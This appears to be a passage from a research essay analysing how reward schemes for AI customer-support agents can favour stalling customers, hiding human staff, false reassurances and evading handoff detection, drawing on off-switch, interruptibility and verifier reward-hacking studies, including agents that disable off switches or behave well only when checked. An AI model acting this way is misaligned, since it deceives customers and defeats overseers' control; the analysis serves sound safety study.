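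That explanation may be right about the confirmed resolutions, but Tabacof says most of the increase came from assumed resolutions, and he expects more customers to leave when replies are slow. If the 2 points and the 0.4 points refer to the same delay, assumed resolutions made up about four fifths of the increase. He also points out that customers don't necessarily see every answer that is delivered. Someone who closed the window during a 20-second delay could presumably count as resolved once the answer arrived.

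The delay didn't change the answers. Customers may have read a slow answer more carefully or given its advice more of a chance, but otherwise Fin solved no more problems than before. A reward based on this resolution rate would therefore favour delay even if it solved no more problems.

Reid's check on the ratio of confirmed to assumed resolutions would probably miss an effect of this size. Suppose Fin resolves half of all conversations, and confirmed resolutions equal 35 percent of assumed ones. If the slower version adds 1.6 percentage points of assumed resolutions and 0.4 points of confirmed ones, the ratio falls only to 34.6 percent. Confirmed resolutions also rise, so the slower version passes on both counts.

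The experiment is indirect evidence about stalling, because Intercom added the delays itself and the customers hadn't necessarily asked for a person. Intercom also chose not to exploit the result, because it thought its business customers would rather have a good experience for their users than a slightly higher resolution rate. By March 2025, Fin typically started its answer after 7 seconds, 60 percent faster than at its slowest. Intercom now adds an artificial delay to some tests to separate the effect of a better answer from the effect of a faster one.

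On the podcast The Experimentation Edge, Tabacof warned against raising only the "deflection side" of resolutions and said that Intercom monitors positive feedback and customer satisfaction to guard against this. Those measures provide little information about customers who leave without saying anything.

### The defence of assumed resolution

Many satisfied customers do leave without a word. Reid said on Chain of Thought that people get their answer and don't bother to thank the bot. He also said that before Fin treats silence as a resolution, it offers a human to anyone who didn't get what they wanted. Silence after that offer is better evidence of satisfaction than silence without it. A company that gave no credit for silence would leave most of its agent's good work unrewarded.

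Even if all of this is true, the reward can still encourage stalling. The defence is about the average silent customer, while training compares what different actions earn with the same kind of customer. Suppose that 90 out of 100 silent customers are satisfied, so counting them all as successes exaggerates only slightly. The agent then learns to stall another 100 customers whom it used to hand over to a human immediately, and 49 of them give up. The company's count of successes rises from 100 to 149, although only 90 are real, and the satisfied share of silent customers falls from 90 to about 60 percent.

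Assumed resolutions can also include customers who were neither satisfied nor silent. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a post on Intercom's user forum, bosbeest (2025) complained that Intercom charged for a resolution whenever an employee corrected a wrong answer before the customer had asked for a person. The business could avoid the charge by letting a stressed customer try the wrong answer first. This gives human employees a reason to delay too, although it comes from the price and not from a training reward. An Intercom employee agreed that stepping in should not be penalised and passed the complaint on. This is one customer's account, and the rule may have changed since 2025.

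### What data would settle the share

The most direct way to find out how many silent customers got what they needed is to ask a sample of them a few weeks later whether the problem was solved. The sample has to be random, and the company has to follow up with people who don't reply at first, or it will hear mostly from the customers most likely to respond.

Reading transcripts takes fewer resources. Castellanos and colleagues labelled 650 ambiguous chats by hand and judged that 342 of the customers had been served and 308 had left before an employee reached them. A model trained on these labels classified 91 of 100 further chats correctly. It classified only about half of the ambiguous chats as abandoned, so the other customers were apparently still there when an answer came. This gives the defence some support, but the labels don't show whether the answer solved the problem.

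A third method estimates hidden failures from the few that are detected. Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov (2026), in *What You Say Versus When You Say It*, used it to look for chats that the system had closed too early, among 70,662 between a food delivery company's customers and its human employees. Since the data didn't identify customers, they searched for new chats that began with a complaint about being cut off. They found 436, which they were able to match to 96 chats that had been closed too early. Another 5,145 chats ended with a clear sign of success, such as thanks, and the outcome of the remaining 65,421 was uncertain.

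The researchers then trained a model to tell the 96 known failures from the uncertain chats. The model gave known failures left out of its training an average score of about 0.007. If every failure is equally likely to come to light, that average estimates the chance that a failure does. Dividing an uncertain chat's score by 0.007 estimates the chance that the chat was a failure. These estimates averaged about 19 percent, with a standard error of 5.6 percentage points.

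If the 19 percent rate holds across the whole dataset, about 13,400 chats failed, and the 436 complaints represent roughly 3 percent of them. If such complaints were a support agent's only recorded failures, q would be about 0.03 and the exit value about 0.84, close to the reward for a real solution. A company with customer identifiers would detect more of the people who come back, including those who don't mention being cut off.

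The assumption that every failure is equally likely to be discovered is doubtful. If persistent customers complain more often and also write differently, the model learns mainly what their failed chats look like. It would then miss some failed chats with hesitant customers, and the estimate would probably be too low.

Thanks are also an imperfect sign of success. On The Experimentation Edge, Tabacof described a version of Fin that could see more of the conversation history. Positive feedback rose sharply, but so did false promises, such as telling a customer that the company would process a refund. When Intercom corrected the prompt, false promises fell to their earlier level, and perhaps half of the gain in positive feedback disappeared. Some customers had apparently been confirming that their problems were resolved when Fin had only made a false promise.

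## When the agent can influence whether the request is made or counted

An agent can ignore a request, or stall after it, only if it controls what happens once the customer has asked. A company can remove that control with software that transfers the customer as soon as it recognises a request, much like the hard rule in Microsoft's 2019 bot. However, whether she asks at all still partly depends on the agent's earlier messages.

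### Two ways to reduce requests

The agent can make a customer less likely to ask for a human. Before she asks, it might tell her that phone queues are over an hour long today. It might falsely say that the bank is already reversing the second charge, so she sees no need to ask. Or, when she asks what else she can do, it might list a help article and an online form but leave out the live chat team. None of this breaks a rule about honouring requests for a human, because she never makes one.

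The other way is to change what the system registers as a request. Suppose the company's software searches her messages for words such as "human", "person" and "representative". The agent asks, "Shall I take this further for you?" and she replies, "Yes, please." She believes she has asked for a human, but the software finds none of the words. If the agent also writes the case notes, it could log "I need to speak to your billing team" as a billing question. In the *RL-ADA* prototype, the agent decides when to use the transfer tool. With that design and no separate detector, her request counts only if the agent interprets her message as one.

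If the system misses a customer's request for a person, this can affect the agent's score as well as the handoff. Under Intercom's rule, for example, a request for a person cancels a resolution, but the rule can apply only to requests the system recognises. If a company used a similar rule in its reward, the agent could get full credit when a customer asked in words the system didn't recognise and then gave up.

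Auditors can find a missed request in the transcript, but they can't find one the customer never made. The company also hopes to see the request rate fall, because an agent that solves more problems gets fewer requests. To tell whether the agent is solving more problems or discouraging requests, the company would have to compare request rates among customers whose problems stayed unsolved, and it often doesn't know who they are.

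### The value of preventing a request

Let h be the probability that the system recognises a request at some point in the conversation, and suppose that a recognised request always forces a handoff. The agent can't solve the problem, so a customer without a recognised request eventually leaves, which earns the agent the exit value E from the previous section. Its average reward is

(1 − h)E − hc.

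If the agent lowers h by d, the average rises by d(E + c).

In the running example, c is 1, and E is 0.5 when the company credits silent exits and records a tenth of failures. Suppose 60 percent of these customers ask for a person after a frank message ("I can't refund this from here"), but 20 percent ask after a false reassurance. The average reward is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.4 for the frank message and 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the reassurance. The gain of 0.6 equals the 0.4 drop in the share of customers who ask, multiplied by 1.5. Under the earlier assumptions about real harm, the reassurance leaves each customer worse off by an average of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.

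The gain shrinks as the company records more failures. The table shows how the agent's average reward changes when h falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

| Recording probability q | Change if silence earns r | Change if silence scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.60 | +0.24 |
| 0.2 | +0.40 | +0.08 |
| 0.25 | +0.30 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.24 |
| 0.8 | −0.80 | −0.88 |

These figures hold only if q is the same however the agent prevents the request. A false reassurance probably raises q, since a customer who expects a refund will look for it and may complain when it doesn't come. If q rises from 0.1 to 0.25, the exit value falls from 0.5 to −0.25, and the reassurance earns 0.8 × (−0.25) − 0.2 × 1 = −0.4, which is no better than the frank message. Leaving the live chat team off a list gives the customer less to complain about, so a company with fairly good records might end up with an agent that tells few lies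 but rarely mentions the human staff.

If the agent has some chance p of solving the problem, pr + (1 − p)E replaces E. The agent then gains by preventing the request when pr + (1 − p)E is greater than −c, the same condition as for keeping a customer who has already asked. With complete records, that again means p above 0.6. At p = 0.9, prevention may do the customer little harm, because she will probably get her refund anyway.

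### What a mandatory handoff rule changes

Without a mandatory rule, an agent facing an unsolvable problem can ignore a request for a human and wait for the customer to leave. It earns 0.5 whether she asks or not, so it has no reason to stop her from asking. With the rule, the agent earns −1 instead of 0.5 for each recognised request. This removes the gain from ignoring requests, but the agent now gains 1.5 for each request it prevents.

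Customers are still better off with the rule. Of 100 customers with unsolvable problems, an agent that ignores every request connects none with a person. An agent that follows the rule connects all 60 who ask after a frank message, or the 20 who still ask after a false reassurance. But in both cases the company's logs would show that the agent honoured every recognised request, and a manager could easily mistake the drop from 60 to 20 for an improvement in the agent's answers.

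*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyses the same gap using a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot can shape the conversation so that the user never tells it to stop, or it can carry on after being told, for example by opening a new chat window. The paper's first requirement, obedience, covers only the second problem. It requires the system to shut down with probability 1 if the human asks, written P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that the test sets the request directly instead of waiting for the human to make it, so an agent that talked every user out of asking could still pass.

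Carey and Everitt therefore add a second requirement, vigilance: the human asks for a shutdown whenever stopping would be better for them than continuing, given the information they have. The third requirement, caution, is that shutting the system down must not leave the human worse off than a neutral baseline. This prevents a system from making itself indispensable, as a support agent might by collecting the customer's documents in a form that employees can't open, so that a transfer means starting again. They prove that a system meeting all three requirements has a non-negative expected value for the human.

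A mandatory handoff rule provides only obedience, and only for requests the system recognises. Vigilance would also require the customer to know roughly how likely the agent is to help her and that she can have a person instead. Carey and Everitt also point out that compensating an agent for what it loses by receiving an instruction doesn't give it a reason to keep the human informed.

### Drawing the incentive as a diagram

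A causal influence diagram shows which parts of a situation affect which others. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out what a trained system could benefit from controlling. Each point in the diagram is a decision, a reward (which the paper calls a utility) or another relevant part of the situation. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and an arrow into a decision comes from something the agent knows when it chooses.

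For a support conversation, take the decision to be the agent's message before any request. At least three paths lead from it to the reward:

- message → what the customer believes about her options → request made → request registered → handoff → reward
- message → wording of her reply → request registered → handoff → reward
- message → problem solved → recorded outcome → reward

Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an instrumental control incentive on something, X, if its choice could change its expected reward through X alone. The test starts from an optimal policy and lets X respond as if the agent had made some other choice, while everything else stays as it would be under that policy. The agent has the incentive if the expected reward changes whichever optimal policy the test starts from. In the running example, the best message is the false reassurance, which earns an average of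 0.2. If the customer asked for a person as often as she would after the frank message, with everything else unchanged, the average would be −0.4. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the request. The incentive is instrumental because the reward doesn't depend directly on requests, and controlling them is only a means of avoiding handoffs.

They also prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a reward. By this test, the support diagram allows one on the customer's beliefs, the wording of her reply, whether she asks for a human and whether the system registers the request. It doesn't allow one on how readily she asked for help before the chat began, because no arrow leads there from the agent's messages. This holds even though the agent would earn more from a customer who was more reluctant to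 ask.

The test shows only that an incentive is possible. A diagram allows an incentive if at least one set of numbers consistent with its arrows produces it. Every row of the table above has the same diagram, but the value of preventing a request falls from 0.6 to zero and then becomes negative. At q = 0.8 the agent gains if the customer asks, so it has an incentive to encourage requests. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of incentives and that the arrows have to be known in advance. For example, a company that believed its detector caught every phrasing would leave the second path out of its diagram.

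The definition also concerns optimal policies, and a trained agent's policy may not be optimal. A negative result is more reliable. If no path runs through the request, the agent can't gain by controlling it, whatever the numerical values. It could still discourage requests as a side effect, perhaps because it copied a brusque style from old transcripts, but its reward wouldn't favour that. The test is therefore better suited to checking a proposed reward than to showing that a deployed agent obstructs customers.

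### The off-switch game

AI researchers have studied a similar problem, in which a human wants to stop a machine that could get more reward by continuing. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model a robot that can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a human decide. The robot aims to benefit the human but isn't sure what the human wants.

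Suppose the robot estimates that its plan has a 70 percent chance of being worth 1 to the human and a 30 percent chance of being worth −4. Acting without asking is worth 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human stops the plan only when it is bad, waiting is worth 0.7 on average. Waiting is the best choice because the human's decision gives the robot new information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

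The robot loses this reason to respect the switch if it is certain of its objective and the human sometimes makes bad choices for achieving that objective. The same happens if the robot treats the human as an ordinary part of the environment, whose choice provides no information about the plan's value.

A support agent trained on r, c and F is in much the same position as the robot that is certain. A request for a person doesn't change those numbers. The agent could infer from the request that p is low, but at q = 0.1 it gets more reward by keeping the customer even when p is zero. The customer chooses by her own interests, which the reward measures badly. She therefore "presses the switch" at the wrong times as measured by the reward, and the theory predicts that the agent will do better by getting around her choice. The robot in the game at least aims to benefit the person at the switch,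 whereas the support agent's reward comes from the company.

Making the agent more uncertain wouldn't necessarily solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who builds a robot for a customer the designer has never met. Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies strengthens its incentive to defer but reduces the value it can provide. For a support agent, the uncertainty would also have to be about what the customer needs, and a reward that assigns a fixed value to each way the conversation can end doesn't depend on those needs.

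Two later papers change the assumptions about the human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human isn't fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper leaves repeated exchanges to future work, although a support customer may well ask more than once. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets the AI know things the human doesn't. Even an AI that shares the goals of a perfectly rational human then sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. A support agent might see in the payment system that a refund has gone through, while the customer sees only the two charges. So an agent that avoids a handoff doesn't necessarily have a bad reward, though in this example it could tell the customer about the refund.

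### Algorithms that ignore or avoid interruption

The off-switch game concerns what a rational agent would choose, but a learning algorithm may not arrive at that choice. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a human shuts the robot down and carries it back inside, so it receives no reward. If the robot learns from these interruptions, it will stay indoors, even though its designers would prefer that it bring in the boxes.

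"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, separate from the task. A safely interruptible robot learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. Q-learning, an algorithm that values each action by assuming the agent will take the best available action next, has this property under certain conditions. Sarsa, which uses the next action the agent actually takes, doesn't have it, but a small change is enough to add it.

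Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this to any situation where something replaces the agent's chosen action with another. They tested four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent unless it first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions then become random.

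| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

The first two ignore that something will override their actions, so they leave the switch alone but also drink the whisky. The last two take the override into account. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward.

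In a third test, a supervisor ran the agent's policy in a simulation. If the policy exploited a flaw in the reward there, the supervisor stopped the agent in the real task. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa exploited the flaw in both places, and the supervisor caught them. Agents trained with evolution strategies learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. This is similar to changing what the system registers, because the policy passed the supervisor's check while still doing what the check was meant to stop.

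When GRPO scores whole conversations, it seems closer to evolution strategies than to Q-learning. If the software forces a handoff and the conversation scores −1, below the group's average, the agent's earlier messages in that conversation become less probable, including any frank message that prompted the request. This is an inference, because Langlois and Everitt didn't test policy-gradient methods. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) does list policy gradient among the methods that aren't safely interruptible without modification. It attributes this to the methods being on-policy, meaning they learn about the policy they are currently following. Langlois and Everitt dispute that explanation, since virtual Sarsa is also on-policy and ignores interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safely interruptible.

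Switching to Q-learning wouldn't necessarily help either. If the training software treats a forced handoff as an action imposed on the agent, the handoff shouldn't affect what the agent learns. But if it treats the customer's request as an event that ends the conversation with a score of −1, the agent will learn to avoid the request like any other bad outcome. A request arrives as text in the transcript, so engineers may well find the second treatment more natural.

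A company also wouldn't want its agent to ignore the possibility of a handoff completely. An agent that acted as if nobody would ever ask for a person would have no reason to discourage requests, but also no reason to write a useful summary for the employee who takes over. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is correct and that human interventions are outside the task, but in customer support the reward may be wrong, and handing over the right cases is part of the job.

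### Learning what makes people stop

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022) deliberately train agents to avoid interruption. In their model, an observer keeps a running total of hidden costs, such as a passenger's discomfort with a self-driving car. The higher the total, the more likely the observer is to end the episode, and the agent earns nothing after that. The algorithm learns the costs from when the observer does and doesn't end the episode.

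The experiment used a simple driving game. Five people marked where they would have stopped the car because of continual discomfort, and a model trained on 512 such examples simulated the passenger. The new algorithm earned an average reward of 8.3, compared with 4.9 for an ordinary policy-gradient method. Adding a fixed penalty for each termination, which resembles a handoff penalty, raised the ordinary method's average to 7.4. The results varied considerably between runs, and the penalty helped much less in another version of the game, where it raised the average from 5.3 to 5.9.

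Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination and maximising reward are aligned, because an agent that lasts longer collects more reward. That seems harmless in the driving game, where the car keeps its passenger mainly by driving in a way the passenger likes. A support agent can avoid a request for a human by solving the customer's problem, but also by persuading the customer that nobody is available. Learning what makes people stop could help it do either.

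Customers can also end a conversation by either leaving or asking for a person, and the agent's reward depends on which they do. In the driving game, every termination stops the flow of reward, so the agent has reason to avoid them all. With E = 0.5, the support agent gets more reward when the customer leaves than when she asks for a person. It therefore gains by learning what makes her ask and avoiding that, while making no effort to keep her from leaving.

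### Whether training one turn at a time removes the incentive

Many of these incentives depend on events several messages later. Someone could object that a company can train its agent by scoring each reply separately, so that the agent would gain nothing from preventing a later request.

If a judge model scores a single-turn reply for accuracy and tone before the customer answers, nothing she does afterwards affects the score. But "single-turn" only means that the agent makes one choice before it receives a score, and that score may still depend on later events. Everitt and colleagues use diagrams with only one decision, which they note can represent either a contextual bandit's single choice or the choice of a whole policy for a longer task. The same path test therefore applies to both single-turn and multi-turn training.

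| What determines the score for a reply | Does a path run through the customer's later request? |
|---|---|
| A judge's opinion of the text | No |
| The customer's next message | Yes, but only if she asks immediately |
| How the whole conversation ended | Yes, whenever she asks |
| A model's prediction that the reply will resolve the problem | No, but the prediction may reflect requests by earlier customers |

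If the score depends only on the customer's next message, it rewards the agent only for immediate effects. Suppose 30 percent of customers ask for a person right after a frank reply and 10 percent right after a discouraging one. If each request lowers the score by 1, the discouraging reply scores 0.2 higher on average. A false promise that only affects whether the customer asks three messages later gains nothing. Scoring whole conversations, as PolyAI does, would reward both the discouraging reply and the false promise if the score also penalised handoffs.

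Microsoft's 2021 experiment with escalations is a real example of a single-choice system whose choice could affect its reward through handoffs, because the reward depended on what the customer did next.

The last row of the table resembles Intercom's resolution model. Everitt and colleagues propose something similar for a system that recommends posts. A system rewarded for clicks may gain by changing users' opinions so that they click more. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The system then has no incentive to change anyone's opinions, because the prediction wouldn't change. But they warn that the model must predict what the original user would click, excluding the effect of posts the user has already read.

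If a resolution model is trained on data that labels silent exits as resolved, it could give high scores to discouraging replies, because some of those customers gave up after receiving one. The agent would then learn to write such replies, even though it had no incentive in training to control a real customer's request. Lowering the handoff penalty and retraining the agent wouldn't remove this behavior, because it would come from the labels used to train the resolution model.

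## Whether training would find the behaviour

Training may not teach an agent to stall even when stalling would earn more reward. GRPO adjusts the probabilities of what the agent did in its sampled conversations, so the starting model has to deflect or stall at least occasionally for training to reinforce that behaviour. Those conversations then have to score above others in the same batch, and the credit has to reach the messages in which the agent stalled. Many trainers also penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model, and a strong enough penalty can limit the behaviour.

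### A batch of four conversations

Suppose the customer who was charged twice has asked for a person, and the agent cannot refund her. The trainers sample four attempts from that point. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer leaves without saying anything, and extra turns carry no penalty.

| Attempt | What happens after the request | Reward | Difference from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
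| 1 | Agent hands over immediately | −1 | −0.5 | −0.58 |
| 2 | Agent hands over immediately | −1 | −0.5 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Agent stalls, she stays, agent hands over | −1 | −0.5 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Agent stalls, she leaves | +1 | +1.5 | +1.73 |

An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards (0.87 here). GRPO raises or lowers the probability of an attempt's messages in proportion to its advantage. The advantages of the two attempts that stall add up to +1.15, and those of the two immediate handoffs add up to −1.15. Training on this batch therefore makes stalling more likely and immediate handoffs less likely, although attempts 1 and 2 did what the customer asked.

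If the company had recorded her departure as a failure, attempt 4 would have scored −4. The average would be −1.75 and the spread 1.30, and every advantage would keep its size but change sign. One recorded failure therefore cancels one assumed success, even though a failure scores 3 points below a handoff and a success only 2 points above it. In batches like this, with a single departure, training favours stalling whenever the company records fewer than half of its failures. Based on the rewards alone, the threshold would be 40 percent.

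Raising F from 4 to 40 wouldn't change the advantages in such a batch. The size of F does matter when a batch contains both a recorded failure and an assumed success. Some variants of GRPO leave out the division, which brings the threshold back to 40 percent.

### Whether the starting model ever stalls

If all four attempts had been immediate handoffs, they would all have scored −1, every advantage would have been zero, and the agent would have learned nothing from them. How often a batch gives the agent something to learn from depends on the starting model.

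Suppose the model stalls for three turns in 5 percent of these conversations. In the earlier example, 48.8 percent of customers left within three turns, and the company recorded a tenth of those departures. About 2.2 percent of attempts would then end in an assumed resolution, and about one in twelve batches of four attempts would contain at least one. A training run with 4,000 such batches would have around 340 examples of successful stalling. If the model stalled only once in 10,000 conversations, the same run would probably have none.

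Most support agents are probably closer to the first case. Language models are trained on many customer service replies, and asking for an order number is a natural response to almost any message.

Results on the customer service benchmark tau-bench suggest how long an agent could draw out a conversation. Each task has a customer profile, instructions for a language model that plays the customer, and a target state for the company's database. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained two models on the airline tasks with a reward that favoured correct bookings. On one flight cancellation, the untrained model took 56 turns and failed, while the trained model succeeded in 28. The untrained model was confused and had no reward for delay, but a different reward could have favoured longer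 conversations.

### How the outcome reaches each message

On tau-bench, an agent earns 1 if the database ends in the target state and 0 otherwise. Plain GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same advantage, so each stalling message in attempt 4 would receive +1.73. Stalling is fairly easy to learn from this crude signal because several messages in the conversation do it. A single false reassurance near the start of a long chat is harder to learn because every later message gets the same credit.

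Modecrua and colleagues tried to assign credit more precisely by comparing the four conversations in each batch turn by turn. Plain GRPO had lowered the larger model's pass rate on new tasks from 58 to 54 percent, while their method raised it to 68 percent with the same kind of reward. However, their method ran for 60 steps and plain GRPO for 480, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

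They then added rewards for individual turns, including 0.3 for looking something up, and the pass rate fell back to 54 percent. Part of the trouble was that lookups also occur in conversations that fail. After the comparison with other attempts, the reward for a lookup came to about +0.05, and adding the outcome's share turned this into −0.65, so training discouraged the lookups the researchers had meant to encourage. They attribute most of the drop to a lower learning rate and only about 5 percent to this reversal. But the reversal would matter to a company that hopes to protect requests for a human with a small bonus for prompt handoffs, because a handoff penalty at the end of the conversation could easily outweigh the bonus.

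The final method discounts later events by 10 percent per turn, so an outcome ten turns away counts for about 35 percent of its value before the comparison within the batch. The last stalling message before a customer leaves therefore gets more credit than an early remark that discouraged her from asking for a human.

The final reward also deducts 0.1 for any tool call that changes something and isn't in the reference answer. This includes calls that transfer a customer to a human employee, so an unnecessary handoff carries a small penalty. Modecrua and colleagues introduced the deduction because such calls were more common in failed conversations (2.6 percent) than in successful ones (1.0 percent). The study doesn't report transfers separately from bookings, cancellations and other changes, so it can't show whether the penalty made the agents reluctant to transfer customers.

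Training can also get stuck on whichever route to the reward is easiest. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) used phone-repair tasks from a newer version of the benchmark, in a mode without a separate simulated customer. With a standard algorithm, the model's early gains came largely from repair steps on the customer's side, and it learned less about using the company's tools. A modified method raised the average reward from 0.20 to 0.50. The result shows how a support agent can come to rely on a shortcut before it learns the work its trainers intended, although asking a customer to restart her phone isn't obstruction.

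### The pull towards the starting model

Trainers often reduce the reward by a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities have moved. A coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) restates the known result that the best policy under this penalty multiplies each option's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

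In the earlier example, stalling for three turns before handing over earned −0.27 on average, compared with −1 for an immediate handoff, a gain of 0.73. If the starting model stalls 5 percent of the time and the agent chooses between these two options, the best policy stalls this often:

| KL coefficient β | Share of requests stalled |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 99% |

A strong penalty can therefore keep stalling rare, but it would equally limit an improvement that raised the reward by 0.73 through better answers. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, raising β to 0.3 lowered the trained model's accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

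Modecrua and colleagues used penalty coefficients between 0.04 and 0.2. Their method rescales the rewards, so these values aren't directly comparable with the table. But they suggest that companies wouldn't choose a penalty strong enough to rule out stalling, because an agent has to be able to change its behaviour to improve.

### What the simulated customer teaches

If the simulated customer never gives up, there are no silent exits, so training would make stalling rarer with even a small penalty for each extra turn. If the customer instead leaves after half of all delays, each stalling turn gains the agent 0.75 on average before any penalty (at q = 0.1), and the agent should easily learn to stall.

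The people who build the simulator may not think of the simulated customer's patience as part of the reward. They might instruct the customer to stop replying if the agent is unhelpful, because real customers do, and also use a metric that counts silence as success. Each choice looks reasonable on its own, but together they reward the agent for being unhelpful. An agent trained this way would still stall after deployment even if its real customers were patient, because its policy no longer changes, and those customers would wait longer.

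A turn limit can have a similar effect. Modecrua and colleagues limited their training conversations to 40 turns. Suppose a containment-weighted reward gives −1 for a transfer but 0 for a conversation that reaches the limit, because that conversation contains neither a handoff nor a recorded failure. The agent then has an incentive to stall even a customer who would never leave the conversation.

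The rule in tau-bench mostly prevents this, since an agent that stalls rarely makes the right bookings. But when the correct response is to refuse a request and change nothing, an agent that stalled until the customer gave up would leave the database in the target state and presumably pass.

Simulated customers also differ from each other. Modecrua and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the customer in training and GPT-4.1 in testing, and they list this difference as a limitation. An agent that has learned how long one model will keep answering questions may have learned little about how long people will.

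Some support agents train without a customer who can react. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) applied GRPO to 4,270 past support conversations. The reward compared the agent's next reply with retrieved evidence and with checked claims that human employees had made at the same point in the conversation. The team aimed to automate more conversations while keeping serious errors below 5 percent, but didn't reward automation itself. No customer can leave during this kind of training, so the agent can't learn from customers who leave silently.

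### Experiments with flawed verifiers

The closest controlled evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program called a verifier checks each answer. If the verifier accepts some wrong answers, they earn the same reward as correct ones. Similarly, if a customer leaves with her problem unsolved and the case is assumed resolved, the support agent earns the same reward as if it had solved the problem.

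In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built a task in which a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule. A correct answer had twelve digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong somewhere before them, so copying the hint earned full reward without solving the task.

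The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. They then ran GRPO with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. The table gives averages over five runs.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the verifier accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct answers | 30.5% | 2.2% |

This took 20 rounds and 320 sampled answers per run. The same pattern appeared in all five runs and in a second set that started from a different mixture. Anyone following only the reward would have seen steady progress. Moya and colleagues also prove that monitoring cannot reveal such errors if it relies only on the training record and the same verifier, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct.

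The starting model made a large difference in a simpler version with no language model, where the researchers could set the initial probabilities exactly. When wrong answers made up 10 percent of accepted answers at the start, correctness rose throughout training. At 30 percent it rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell from the beginning. An agent that rarely stalls might therefore improve at first, as it learns to solve more problems. A company that found better service early in training couldn't assume the improvement would continue.

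### Errors that pay everywhere and errors that pay rarely

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training amplifies a model's existing errors or merely passes them on. Li and colleagues suggest that this depends partly on how widely training rewards the same error.

Researchers trained a very small model on 64 multiplication questions, using a verifier that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. In some versions every question had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others several or all of the questions shared one. The number of verifier mistakes was the same in every version. Before reinforcement learning, about 13 percent of accepted answers were wrong on average. Reinforcement learning with GRPO lowered this share by 10 percentage points when each question had its own wrong answer and raised it by 66 points when all the questions shared one.

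All the questions use the same model, so when an answer is rejected on one question, training makes it less likely on that question and, to some extent, on the others. If a wrong answer is accepted on only one question, training on the 63 questions where it is rejected makes it less likely there too. In a related test, Li and colleagues removed this effect by giving each question its own copy of the model.

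Stalling could easily be the kind of error that is rewarded in many situations. "Could you describe the problem again?" fits a double charge, a locked account or a missing parcel, and a rule that counts a customer's silence as success would reward it in all three. If stalling were rewarded in only one narrow situation, training on everything else might suppress it there too. A company would create such a situation if its reward copied Intercom's exception for customers who stop replying while Fin collects details, and penalised silent exits everywhere else.

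Li and colleagues derive an approximate rule that training makes a wrong answer more likely when the verifier accepts that answer at a higher rate than it accepts the model's answers overall. If 80 percent of stalled conversations count as successes, stalling should become more common while the agent's overall success rate is 60 percent and less common once it reaches 90 percent. However, the rule leaves out other effects of about the same size, and in the experiments, whether wrong answers became more or less likely also depended on the size of the training steps.

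Their model has about 100,000 parameters, far fewer than any support agent, and a larger model may be better at learning different behaviour for different situations. Experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest this, since their 8-billion-parameter model learned to treat vulnerable users differently even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable.

### How close these experiments come

In some respects, a support agent would have a stronger incentive to learn the bad behaviour than the models in the verifier experiments did. In the digit task, correct and copied answers both earned 1, and the models learned to copy because copying was easier and already common. In the running example, an assumed resolution earns +1 and a handoff −1, so the reward itself favours the bad behaviour.

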